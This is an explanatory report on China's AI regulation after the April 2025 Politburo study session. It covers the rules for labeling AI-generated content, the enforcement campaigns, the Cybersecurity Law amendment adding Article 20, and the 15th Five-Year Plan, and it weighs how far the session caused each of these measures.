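# China's AI laws and plans after the April 2025 Politburo study session: content labels, the Cybersecurity Law and the 15th Five-Year Plan

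## What the April 2025 study session asked for, and how Party instructions become rules in China

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through national laws, agency rules, technical standards and Communist Party policy documents. On 25 April 2025 Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, told the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party, that the country had to write such rules faster. Three instruments followed within a year. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content (the Labeling Measures) took effect on 1 September 2025. An amendment of 28 October 2025 added the first article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities for 2026 to 2030, covers AI in both the Party's proposal of October 2025 (the Recommendations) and the full text of March 2026 (the Outline).

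The session's role in bringing these about is less clear than the order of events suggests, because officials were already drafting two of the three before Xi spoke.

### The session and its lecturer

A study session is a Politburo meeting on a single subject, at which an outside expert usually lectures and Xi then gives a speech. The Politburo holds one roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology, Party staff choose the expert and shape the lecture to the leader's priorities, with as many as three dress rehearsals. A professor who lectured in 2013 said preparation took more than three months. ChinaTalk describes the sessions as mostly settling and publicising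 views the leader already holds, and only sometimes signalling new action.

According to Yiyi Lu, a scholar quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the uses of study sessions include sending signals to lower officials and helping to get policy carried out. The message of the April 2025 session spread quickly. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the official summary third on its list of required study for staff and students in May, and Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* described provincial leaders scrambling to show that they were in line. Ministries sometimes cite a session in their own documents. ChinaTalk notes that the industry ministry's 2021 opinions on blockchain quoted a 2019 session.

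The lecturer in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition. Zheng had earlier called AI a double-edged sword and wanted lawyers and philosophers to help deal with its risks. The Party did not publish the lecture. The public readout, a summary of the session by the state news agency Xinhua, consists almost entirely of Xi's remarks.

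### What Xi asked for

Most of the readout is about developing AI. Xi acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for China to master high-end chips and foundational software so that its AI would not depend on foreign suppliers. He also wanted more computing infrastructure, more open data, support through taxes and government procurement, and AI education at every level of school.

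One paragraph deals with risk. AI, Xi said, brings unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese text, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) prints beside an English translation, then sets out two tasks and an aim:

- Officials are to speed up the making and improvement of four kinds of rule: laws and regulations (法律法规), the policy system (政策制度), application standards (应用规范) and ethical rules (伦理准则).
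- They are to build systems for technology monitoring (技术监测), early warning of risks (风险预警) and emergency response (应急响应).
- The aim is AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

An earlier paragraph contains a general call to improve the institutions that supervise AI. Xi did not set a deadline, assign the work to an agency, name a statute or mention labels on AI-generated content.

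Two of the terms are hard to translate into English. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) uses "application standards", while CSIS translates the Chinese word for "standards", *guifan*, as "norms" and CSET translates it as "specifications". *Guifan* is looser than *biaozhun*, the word for the numbered technical standards that China issues. *Biaozhun* occurs only in the readout's paragraph on international affairs, so the readout gives little support for treating any particular national standard as something Xi ordered. The word for "safe", *anquan*, also means "secure", and covers both a model that behaves as intended and a network that resists attack.

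The international paragraph presents AI as a public good for humanity. Xi promised to help poorer countries build their technical capacity and called for an early global framework of governance rules and standards.

### How specialists read it at the time

Much of the regulatory language dates from the Politburo's one earlier study session on AI, in October 2018. DigiChina's translation of the 2018 summary includes "secure, reliable, and controllable", the same phrase in Chinese as in 2025, and a call to establish laws, institutions and ethical principles for AI. In 2018, however, Xi linked that call to research on legal and ethical questions, and spoke of risk only as something to analyse and prevent. The word "unprecedented" and the sequence of monitoring, warning and response were new in 2025.

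Specialists disagreed about how much the change mattered in Webster and Loke's *Forum*, a collection of short comments published by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns to date and expected "imminent regulatory action". Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, agreed that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a document, but concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They found precedents for the monitoring and response systems in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan as revised in February 2025. They added that the standard-setting agencies already had detailed work plans, so it was unclear whether Xi's words would speed anything up.

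Other contributors focused more on industry. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a direct response to American export controls. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, saw a strategy of winning through widespread use of AI rather than by racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks.

Helen Toner of CSET was struck that the readout does not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or AGI. Toner thought the choice of a lecturer from an older branch of machine learning fit with these omissions. Wagner and Zhou also noted that Xi gave no concrete example of a risk. ChinaTalk found the risk language striking but was wary of it, because a Party decision of July 2024 had already called for an AI safety supervision system and little of substance had followed.

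Singer was right that regulation was close. But Wagner and Zhou's caution still seems more useful for understanding the laws and rules of 2025, because agencies had started work on both the labeling rules and the Cybersecurity Law revision well before the April study session.

### From Party wish to binding rule

A remark by Xi can bind companies only if it is written into another kind of document. These documents differ considerably in who issues them and in the consequences of ignoring them.

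| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Party recommendation | The Party's Central Committee | Directs the Party and, through it, the government; not law |
| Five-year plan | The State Council (the cabinet) drafts it; the National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, approves it | Commits government bodies; carries no penalties for companies |
| Law | The NPC or its Standing Committee, the smaller body that passes most laws | Binds everyone; ranks below only the constitution |
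| Departmental rule | Ministries and other agencies with rulemaking power, by signed order | Binds those within its scope; ranks below laws and State Council regulations |
| Normative document | The same agencies, usually by notice | Should have no force of law of its own |
| Mandatory national standard | The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration | Fixes technical requirements that those it covers must meet |
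| Enforcement campaign | For online content, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator | Creates no new duty; concentrates inspection and punishment on chosen problems for a limited time |

The National Development Planning Law of 12 March 2026 links the first two rows by fixing their order: the Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan from them, and the NPC reviews and approves it. Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reported that lawmakers passed the law on the day they approved the Outline, so it wrote down existing practice and did not govern the drafting of that plan. According to Wei's comparison of drafts in *Law on National Development Plans* (2026), the final text is addressed mainly to officials. Departments and localities must keep their policies in line with the plan, and their record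 in carrying it out counts when superiors assess them. The liability clause covers state personnel who abuse their power or neglect their duties, but China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) describes the standards of accountability for unauthorised changes as too vague to be effective. A sentence about AI in the plan is therefore best understood as an instruction to regulators and ministries, who may or may not turn it into a rule.

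The Party influences laws largely by shaping the legislative agenda. The NPC Standing Committee works from a five-year legislative plan that the Party's central leadership must approve, according to NPC Observer (2023), a site that follows the legislature. A 2023 change to the Legislation Law also directs the Standing Committee to prioritize "emerging" fields, which include AI, according to NPC Observer's *NPC 2023* (2023). The Party's link to the CAC is more direct. The CAC issues rules as a government regulator, but it is also the executive arm of a Party commission that Xi chairs, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*.

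A document's title is a poor guide to its legal rank. Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) advises readers to look for an order signed by the head of the department. A text with such an order is a departmental rule; otherwise it is probably a normative document, even if its title contains "measures". The CAC and three other agencies issued the Labeling Measures under a notice rather than a signed order, as reproduced in Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so on this test they are a normative document. Their provisions fit this reading. Article 13 sets no penalties and refers the authorities to other laws and rules for them, while Article 11 requires service providers to meet mandatory national standards as well. The practical force of the Measures therefore comes mostly from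 these other laws, rules and standards.

The most important of those are three earlier sets of rules. Provisions of 2021 on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, made companies intervene in what their systems recommend and gave users new rights. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, provisions of 2022 on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made media such as deepfakes, required providers to watermark AI-generated content. Interim measures of 2023 extended regulation to generative AI services. All three rank well below national laws. Interviewed in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin recommended eventually moving the requirements on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment into higher-level legislation, to give them more authority.

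### Timeline, March 2025 to November 2026

- 14 March 2025: the CAC published the Labeling Measures, which the four agencies had signed on 7 March.
- 25 April 2025: the Politburo held its study session on AI. Xinhua issued the readout the next day.
- 1 September 2025: the Labeling Measures and a mandatory standard on labeling methods took effect.
- 23 October 2025: the Central Committee adopted the Recommendations. Their publication followed on 28 October, according to Xinhua's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025).
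- 28 October 2025: the NPC Standing Committee adopted the Cybersecurity Law amendment, including Article 20.
- 1 January 2026: the amendment took effect.
- March 2026: the Standing Committee promised further research on AI legislation in its annual report, which China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) covered. On 12 March the NPC approved the Outline.
- May 2026: the State Council undertook to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation in its agenda for the year, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026).
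- 6 November 2026: the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and amended 15 laws, among them the Emergency Response Law, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported.

### The problem of cause

Work on the labeling rules and the Cybersecurity Law revision began before the April 2025 session, although the timeline can make them look like the execution of an order given there. The Labeling Measures had been out in draft since September 2024, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025), and the final text appeared six weeks before the session. The accompanying technical standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), is dated 28 February 2025. Xi's speech at the session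 therefore cannot have caused either. The revision of the Cybersecurity Law began in 2022, so the session could at most have affected its later stages, including its provisions on AI.

Chinese AI rules also tend to start below the top leadership and take years to develop. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) calls this process a "policy funnel" and traces the deep synthesis rules back to public alarm over face-swap videos. From 2017 to 2020 the concern moved through the bureaucracy, while regulators tried stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical bodies for options. Agencies may even have influenced the April 2025 session. If it took about three months to prepare, the staff could have drawn on drafts the agencies already had.

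The five-year plan poses a different difficulty. Both the Recommendations and the Outline came after April 2025, but the leaders behind the Recommendations also held the session, so similar wording may only show that they had not changed their minds.

A citation of the session in an agency's own document, as the industry ministry did with blockchain, would be good evidence of influence. So would a provision that was absent from drafts before April 2025 and added afterwards, particularly if it used the language of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. "Safe, reliable and controllable" proves very little, since Xi was already using the phrase in 2018. Even the newer language needs some care, because Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in an emergency plan that predated the session by two months.

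## The labeling rules for AI-generated content

The Labeling Measures add detail to labeling duties in the earlier rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. According to the CAC's Q&A, which accompanies the text in 国家互联网信息办公室's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the Measures are meant to establish which content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from.

The Measures use two kinds of label. An explicit label is a mark that people can see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a video, and is there to alert them. An implicit label is a record in the file's data that users do not readily notice. The next service that handles the file can use it to recognise the content as AI-generated and identify its maker.

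### Who has to do what

Companies whose tools generate content have the most obligations. Article 4 requires an explicit label whenever a service could confuse or mislead the public, a test taken from the deep synthesis rules of 2022. The technical standard's examples include chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping and the generation of images, music and video, so few consumer tools are likely to be exempt. A video needs a label on its opening frame and around the player. If users can download or export the content, the file must also contain an explicit label.

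Article 5 adds the implicit label. Providers must record in the file's metadata (the descriptive information in its header) that the content is AI-generated, along with their name or code and a reference number. The article only encourages watermarks, which hide a signal in the picture or sound itself.

Article 9 lets users request a copy without an explicit label. The AI provider may supply one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labeling. It must also keep logs, including who received the copy, for at least six months. The exception does not cover the implicit label. The CAC says the user must still declare and label the content before publishing it.

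Article 6 covers platforms that carry other people's content, such as the video app Douyin. A platform checks the metadata, then whether the user has declared the content AI-made, and then whether it has itself detected signs of AI generation. The notice it shows beside the post depends on what it finds. Inside Privacy (2025), a law-firm blog, calls the three findings "confirmed", "possible" and "suspected". The technical standard gives each finding a code for the metadata.

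| Finding | What triggers it | What the notice tells the public | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The metadata identifies the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| Possible | The metadata has no implicit label, but the user declares the content as AI-generated | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Suspected | There is no implicit label or declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

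In all three cases the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the metadata. It must give users a way to label their posts and remind them to do so.

The Measures do not require platforms to search for AI content. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, confirmed this in a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Yu explained that the drafters had considered how well platforms could recognise such content. A platform that finds traces of AI generation must add a notice, but the Measures do not specify how thoroughly it must check.

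App stores and users have fewer duties under the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which AGORA provides in English. Article 7 requires a store reviewing an app to ask whether it offers generative AI and, if so, to check the developer's labeling materials. Article 10 requires users who post AI-generated content to declare it and use the platform's labeling function. It also forbids anyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, supplying tools for doing so, or harming others' rights through improper labeling.

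### What the technical standard requires

The Measures mostly ask for "conspicuous" labels in "appropriate" places. The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, turns this into measurements. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a written label must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", together with a word for "generated" or "synthesized". The other requirements depend on the medium:

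- **Text:** a written label or a small "AI" corner mark at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.
- **Images:** a written label at an edge or corner, with characters at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side.
- **Video:** the same position and minimum height, on the opening frame, for at least two seconds at normal playback speed.
- **Audio:** a spoken notice at normal speed, or the rhythm short–long, short–short, which is Morse code for "AI". Either can come at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in between.
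- **Virtual scenes:** a written label at an edge or corner of the opening frame, again at least 5% of the shortest side in height.

The implicit label is a metadata field whose name must include "AIGC", short for AI-generated content. It has seven entries. One holds the code 1, 2 or 3. Two identify the generator and the number it gave the item, and two more do the same for the platform. The last two can hold security information from the generator and the platform, such as a digital signature that would reveal tampering.

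Each file may have only one such label. When a generator first creates it, the generator's details also go into the platform entries. Yu writes that the label only needs to keep information about the last platform to carry the file, because a full history would cost more to transmit and store.

An August 2025 practice guide explains how to write the metadata field into common image formats, including JPEG, PNG and GIF. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI generated synthetic image content* describes the guide's general scheme as based on XMP, an existing metadata standard. The mandatory standard permits watermarks but does not require them.

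### One video, from generation to upload

Suppose someone uses a video generator to make a vertical clip of a flooded street, with a frame of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels. The generator must put a label in characters at least 54 pixels high at an edge or corner of the opening frame and keep it there for two seconds. It must also show a notice around its player. It enters code 1, its own name and a number for the clip in the metadata. The downloaded file contains both the visible label and the metadata.

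The user then uploads the clip to a video platform and should declare that it is AI-generated. The platform reads code 1 in the metadata and adds a notice that the content is AI-generated. It replaces the platform entries with its own name and number, leaving the generator's details in place. If another user reposts the file on a second platform, that platform's details replace the first one's, so the metadata identifies the generator and the latest platform.

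A user can remove a clip's metadata without much skill, since a screen recording is a new file with a new header. If the user then declares that the clip is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the user doesn't declare it but the corner label is still visible, the platform can detect the label and mark the clip as suspected AI-generated content. If the user has also cropped out the label, viewers see a notice only if the platform detects other traces of generation.

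A copy obtained under Article 9 has no visible label but keeps its metadata, so a platform that receives the file intact still adds the full notice. If the user strips the metadata, neither label remains. The generator's log may still show who received the copy, but investigators would have to work out which generator made the copy before the log is deleted.

### Enforcement and later extensions

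On 30 April 2025, five days after the study session, the CAC launched a campaign against AI misuse as part of Qinglang ("clear and bright"), its series of enforcement campaigns. The CAC had announced its Qinglang tasks for the year on 21 February, and according to Inside Privacy they already included stronger labeling of AI content, so the campaign may not have been a response to Xi, despite the timing.

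Yu's article does not support a link to the April session either. It presents the labeling system as carrying out the Party's July 2024 decision and quotes Xi's remarks at a November 2025 study session, but does not mention the one in April. A CAC official writing about AI rules would have had good reason to cite the April session if it had played a part.

The 2025 campaign ran for three months, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026), so it ended before the Labeling Measures took effect. It also covered much more than labels. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported that its targets in Shanghai included tools that undress people in photographs, unauthorised cloning of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services.

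Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, described a February 2026 action as the first major labeling enforcement the regulator had disclosed since the rules took effect. It covered accounts on Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat. According to TechNode, the violations included invented incidents and impersonation of public figures as well as missing labels.

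A case against three products of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, focused more narrowly on labels. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that inspectors had found labeling failures at CapCut, a video editor; Maoxiang (also called Catbox), an app for AI characters; and Dreamina, an image and video generator. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local regulators summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI rules and the Measures, whose Article 13 sets no penalty of its own. The Cybersecurity Law allows fines, but neither Jiang nor TechNode mentions one in this case.

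Two days later the CAC began a four-month campaign against AI-generated disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade content that it called "digital swill". The campaign also covered model registration and the security of training data, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported the campaign's results in September. The CAC's fuller notice, in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), sorts its example cases into seven groups, none of which is about missing labels.

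In May 2026 the CAC extended labeling to short videos of every kind. Platforms must make uploaders choose a tag before publishing and must also tag existing videos, MLex (2026) reported. The six choices are fiction, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion and "no label needed". In July, 新华网's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026) reported the first results, including action against accounts and platforms that had labeled short videos improperly.

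| Action | Reported results | What the totals cover |
|---|---|---|
| Qinglang campaign on AI misuse, first phase, April to June 2025 (The Next Web) | More than 3,500 products, 960,000 items and 3,700 accounts | AI misuse in general, before the Measures took effect |
| Action on unlabeled AI content, February 2026 (TechNode) | 13,421 accounts and over 543,000 items | Missing labels, mixed with fabrication and impersonation |
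| Short-video tags, May to July 2026 (新华网) | Over 241,000 videos removed, 21,000 accounts penalised, 1.275 million tags added or corrected | All kinds of tag; the published cases concern staged stories |
| Campaign on AI misuse, April to September 2026 (Xinhua) | More than 5.61 million items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps | AI misuse in general |

None of these totals covers AI labeling alone, although the February figures come close. The totals are also poor measures of compliance, because a higher number of removals could mean more violations or more thorough searches by regulators and platforms. The CAC has not published an estimate of how much AI content people post without a label.

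The most recent extension of the rules covers micro-dramas, which are serials with very short episodes. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of a micro-drama made with AI has needed a notice in a prominent place, according to 香港中通社's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Yu also promised labeling guides for AI agents and digital humans.

### How well the labels work

The main evidence on compliance comes from the regulator. In the article translated by Geopolitechs, Yu reported that in the first four months the major generators had labeled more than 150 billion items and supplied over a billion labeled files, and that platforms had added notices to more than 220 million items. These numbers are large enough to suggest that companies did not ignore the rules, but they do not show what share of AI content was labeled or how many of the labels were correct.

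Yu also cited a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, the body behind the practice guides. One month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% thought the labels helped them identify AI content. Yu did not report the sample size or how the committee chose respondents. These results do not show whether people could spot an AI-made video that had no label.

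Yu's conclusion that mainstream services had "largely complied" was probably too generous. Less than three months later, inspectors found failures in three products of one of China's biggest AI companies.

About a month after the short-video order, reporters from the state broadcaster CCTV tried posting on 12 platforms. Ten made users choose a tag, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let them publish without one, according to 央视新闻's *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码* (2026). All 12 had taken part in a trial of the tags since March. The test is useful because it did not rely on the companies' word, but it only covered whether a menu appeared, and a user could still choose the wrong tag.

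No one appears to have published an independent audit of AI labeling on Chinese services, or a test of how often the AIGC metadata or any watermark survives compression, editing and reposting on them. Auditors would need to upload known AI-made files, with and without metadata, alongside human-made ones, and count the notices that platforms added. Without such an audit, the reliability of the "confirmed" and "suspected" findings is largely unknown.

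### Objections and replies

The most serious weakness is that labels are easy to remove. Yu acknowledges that the industry regards watermarking as robust, but argues that it demands more technical skill than many small and medium-sized sites have. Article 10 does ban removal tools, and the metadata has spare fields for digital signatures. A signature would help if someone altered a label, for example to blame another company, but not much if someone deleted the metadata, because that would delete the signature too. The system therefore works best with people who are not trying to deceive anyone, although disinformation is one of the main problems the CAC wants it to address.

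False positives are a problem for honest users. In November 2026 the Beijing Internet Court publicised the case of a user, Tang, whose short written answer a platform had identified as unlabeled AI content. The platform hid the answer and barred Tang from posting for a day. In court it said that both software and human reviewers had reached this conclusion, but refused to explain the method, calling it a trade secret. According to 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026), the judges accepted that platforms may check for AI content, but held that a penalty needs a reasonable basis. They reasoned that Tang could not be expected to have drafts of a brief, spontaneous text, whereas the platform controlled the software and could explain its result. The court ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete the violation from its records.

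The platform had gone further than Article 6 requires. Under the Measures, a platform that suspects a post is AI-generated puts a notice beside it rather than removing it. But regulators penalise platforms that miss unlabeled content, which gives platforms a reason to be too strict, and the Measures contain no appeal procedure for users. The ruling supplies part of such a procedure by making platforms justify their findings. *平台删除未标识AI生成文章称“技术秘密无需向作者解释* (费, 2026) reports that the court received 6,909 disputes over platform penalties in the first ten months of 2026, up from 311 in all of 2024. It is hard to know how many of these users need the new protection, because the disputes also cover matters such as frozen shop payments and banned livestreams.

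The drafters were concerned from the start about costs to small firms and made several concessions. According to a Q&A from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), watermarks in media files and implicit labels within text remain voluntary because they are technically difficult or could raise companies' costs. The CAC also gave companies about six months to prepare and allowed cheap options such as the corner mark and the Morse signal. Officials have not published figures for what compliance costs a small company, so it is unclear whether these concessions are enough. They also weaken the system because, with watermarks optional, most files depend on metadata that a screen recording removes.

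## The Cybersecurity Law amendment and its AI article

The 2016 Cybersecurity Law requires companies to protect their networks and remove prohibited content. It also contains penalties that regulators can apply when lower-ranking rules, such as the Labeling Measures, have none of their own. The amendment of 28 October 2025 raised many of those penalties, a project the CAC had begun in 2022. It also added Article 20 on AI, a largely separate change that entered the bill only in the last weeks of drafting.

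### How AI got into the amendment

The CAC published its first draft of the amendment in September 2022 but never finalised it. The draft dealt mainly with legal liability in network operations, critical infrastructure, online information and personal data, according to Dong, Guo and colleagues (2022) in *Cybersecurity Law Exposure Draft Released*. It aimed to bring penalties closer to those in two 2021 data laws, according to DigiChina. Digital Policy Alert's *Consultation closed on Cybersecurity Law Amendments* reports that the draft would have allowed fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of a company's annual turnover for particularly serious violations.

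The comment period for a second draft ran from 28 March to 27 April 2025, and the Politburo held its study session two days before it closed. Hunton's *China Regulator Proposes Amendments to Cybersecurity Law* (2025) describes this draft, too, as a revision of the liability provisions. Fan and Zhou's *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments* discusses the draft's main changes and lists none on AI.

The bill had its first reading in the NPC Standing Committee on 8 September 2025. Xinhua's *China mulls amendment to cybersecurity law to strengthen legal responsibilities* (2025) again covered only liability and consistency with other laws, and MLex's *China's top legislature issues draft cybersecurity law amendment for public comment* (2025) noted that the text mirrored the CAC's March draft. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) confirms that the bill still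 had no AI content at this stage, more than four months after Xi's speech.

The NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which revises bills between readings, went through the draft article by article on 28 September, with CAC officials present, and met again on 15 October. In its report of 24 October, translated in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the committee recommended adding a provision on AI. It attributed the idea to some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public, who wanted the law to support AI innovation and infrastructure and to prevent risks. The report does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell who pressed hardest for the provision.

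The late addition of Article 20 is consistent with the session having had some influence, and statements by Wang Xiang, spokesman for the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, are more direct evidence. According to China Policy's *rationale behind Cybersecurity Law revision*, Wang presented the AI provision as following Xi's directives. In China Daily's *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI* (2025), he said the goal was "beneficial, safe and equitable" development, a phrase that also appears in the April readout.

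But if Xi had wanted AI in this law, the drafters could have added it over the summer, before the first reading. Wang may also have been using standard Party language to explain a decision that lawmakers had reached for other reasons. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) mentions one such reason: China had 515 million generative AI users in June 2025, twice as many as six months earlier. The session seems more likely to have shaped what the AI article covers than to have caused lawmakers to write it.

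The wording changed once more before the vote on 28 October. The committee had proposed that the state "innovate and enhance AI safety supervision", but the adopted text omits "innovate" and refers only to strengthening supervision. The committee had also proposed that the state promote the healthy development of AI, and the adopted text adds its "application". These edits give slightly more emphasis to the use of AI but do not change the article's legal effect.

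### What Article 20 contains

The article has two paragraphs, and the first begins with industrial policy. According to CSET's translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), the state supports basic AI research and the development of key technologies such as algorithms. It also promotes the building of infrastructure, namely training data (the material from which models learn) and computing power. Xi had asked for all of this in April 2025, along with advanced chips and foundational software, which the article does not mention.

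The article next provides that the state "improves AI ethical norms", without specifying their content or who should write them. China has had AI ethics guidelines since 2021, so in practice the clause supports work that ministries already had under way.

The clause on risk in Article 20 commits the state to strengthen "risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". Xi wanted three systems, for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Article 20 mentions only the first, but the other two appear in Chapter V, "Monitoring, Early Warning, and Emergency Response", which the amendment left unchanged. That chapter requires the CAC to coordinate work to collect information on threats, issue warnings and prepare emergency plans, with regular drills.

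Chapter V covers cybersecurity incidents, however, and the law defines cybersecurity in terms of reliable networks and intact, confidential data. An attack that took an AI service offline would qualify, but a chatbot that gave users dangerous medical advice while its servers ran normally probably would not. Article 20 could have extended Chapter V's rules to failures like the chatbot's, but it does not refer to that chapter.

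The first paragraph ends with the promotion of AI's application and healthy development. The second paragraph supports new methods of managing cybersecurity and the use of "AI and other new technologies" to protect networks. Most of this text comes from a sentence in the 2016 law that supported new management methods and new network technologies. The amendment moved that sentence here and added AI.

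None of these clauses requires a company to do anything. The subject of every sentence is "the state", whereas the law's binding provisions specify steps that "network operators shall" take. Article 20 is also in the chapter on support and promotion, among articles on training and public education. The law's penalty provisions identify the articles they enforce by number, and none lists Article 20, so a regulator cannot fine a company for violating it. The article also sets no deadline or target for judging the state's own performance.

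Wang called the AI article a provision of principle (原则性规定), the state broadcaster CCTV reported. Inside Privacy notes that it lacks implementation mechanisms but expects more specific regulations or technical standards to follow. According to Caixin, the lawyer Zhang Yanlai thinks the article provides a legal foundation for such rules. That could matter because China's Legislation Law does not let ministries impose new duties on companies without a basis in a national law or a State Council act. But it is debatable how far such a general provision can support new duties, and the CAC had already regulated algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots without it.

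Zou Xuegeng, a law professor writing in the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, argues that Article 20 turns governance experience scattered across earlier regulations into statute (*Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*, translated by Cowhig, 2026). Article 20 does this for the general principle that development and safety deserve equal weight, but not for the duties in those regulations. It doesn't mention labeling, algorithm registration or security assessment, which all remain in lower-ranking rules.

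### The changes that bind companies

The rest of the amendment hardly mentions AI but has much more practical effect. The law applies to "network operators", or anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one, including companies that offer AI online. Stricter rules apply to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public.

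The table compares the main limits before and after 1 January 2026. The old figures come from the Library of Congress's *China* and from Fan and Zhou, and the new ones come from CSET's translation.

| Provision | Before | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to protect a network: critical infrastructure operators (Article 61, formerly 59) | Up to 1 million yuan | Up to 10 million yuan |
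| Failure to protect a network: other operators (Article 61, formerly 59) | Up to 100,000 yuan | Up to 2 million yuan for severe consequences |
| Failure to stop prohibited content (Article 69, formerly 68 and 69) | Up to 500,000 yuan | Up to 10 million yuan |
| Sale of key network equipment without the required certification or testing (Article 63) | No corresponding penalty | Up to five times the illegal gains, or up to 100,000 yuan if gains are small or absent |
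| Conduct abroad (Article 77, formerly 75) | Covered harm to critical infrastructure with grave consequences | Covers any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity |

Under Article 61, a company that neglects its security duties first faces an order to correct the problem, a warning and perhaps a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. If it refuses, or if harm follows, the fine rises to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan. A large data leak raises the fine to between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. An AI company that lost its users' chat records through poor security could face a fine in that range.

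The highest fines, from 2 million to 10 million yuan, are for exceptionally severe consequences, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions. The Library of Congress reads them as applying only to critical infrastructure operators, but the text is less definite because it refers back to violations by both groups. An ordinary company whose negligence brought down a power grid might therefore also face these fines. Managers and staff directly responsible can also be fined up to 1 million yuan.

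Article 69 probably matters more to AI companies. An operator that discovers prohibited information published by its users must stop it from spreading, delete it, keep records and report it. In the most serious cases, regulators can now fine an operator that fails to do this up to 10 million yuan, and they also order measures that range from suspending its business to revoking its licence. This rule clearly covers a platform full of AI-made fake news reports. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot's own answers, since the duty applies to what users publish. But the article also punishes operators that ignore a regulator's order to stop transmitting prohibited information, whoever or whatever produced it.

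The new maximum is still far below what the 2022 draft would have allowed. For the largest technology companies, a fine of 10 million yuan is a minor expense, and the threat of having a service suspended or a licence withdrawn is likely to deter them more. The amendment also allows regulators some leniency, because Article 73 requires them to apply the general law on administrative penalties, which permits reduced punishment or none in certain circumstances. Fan and Zhou give the example of first-time minor violations that a company promptly corrects.

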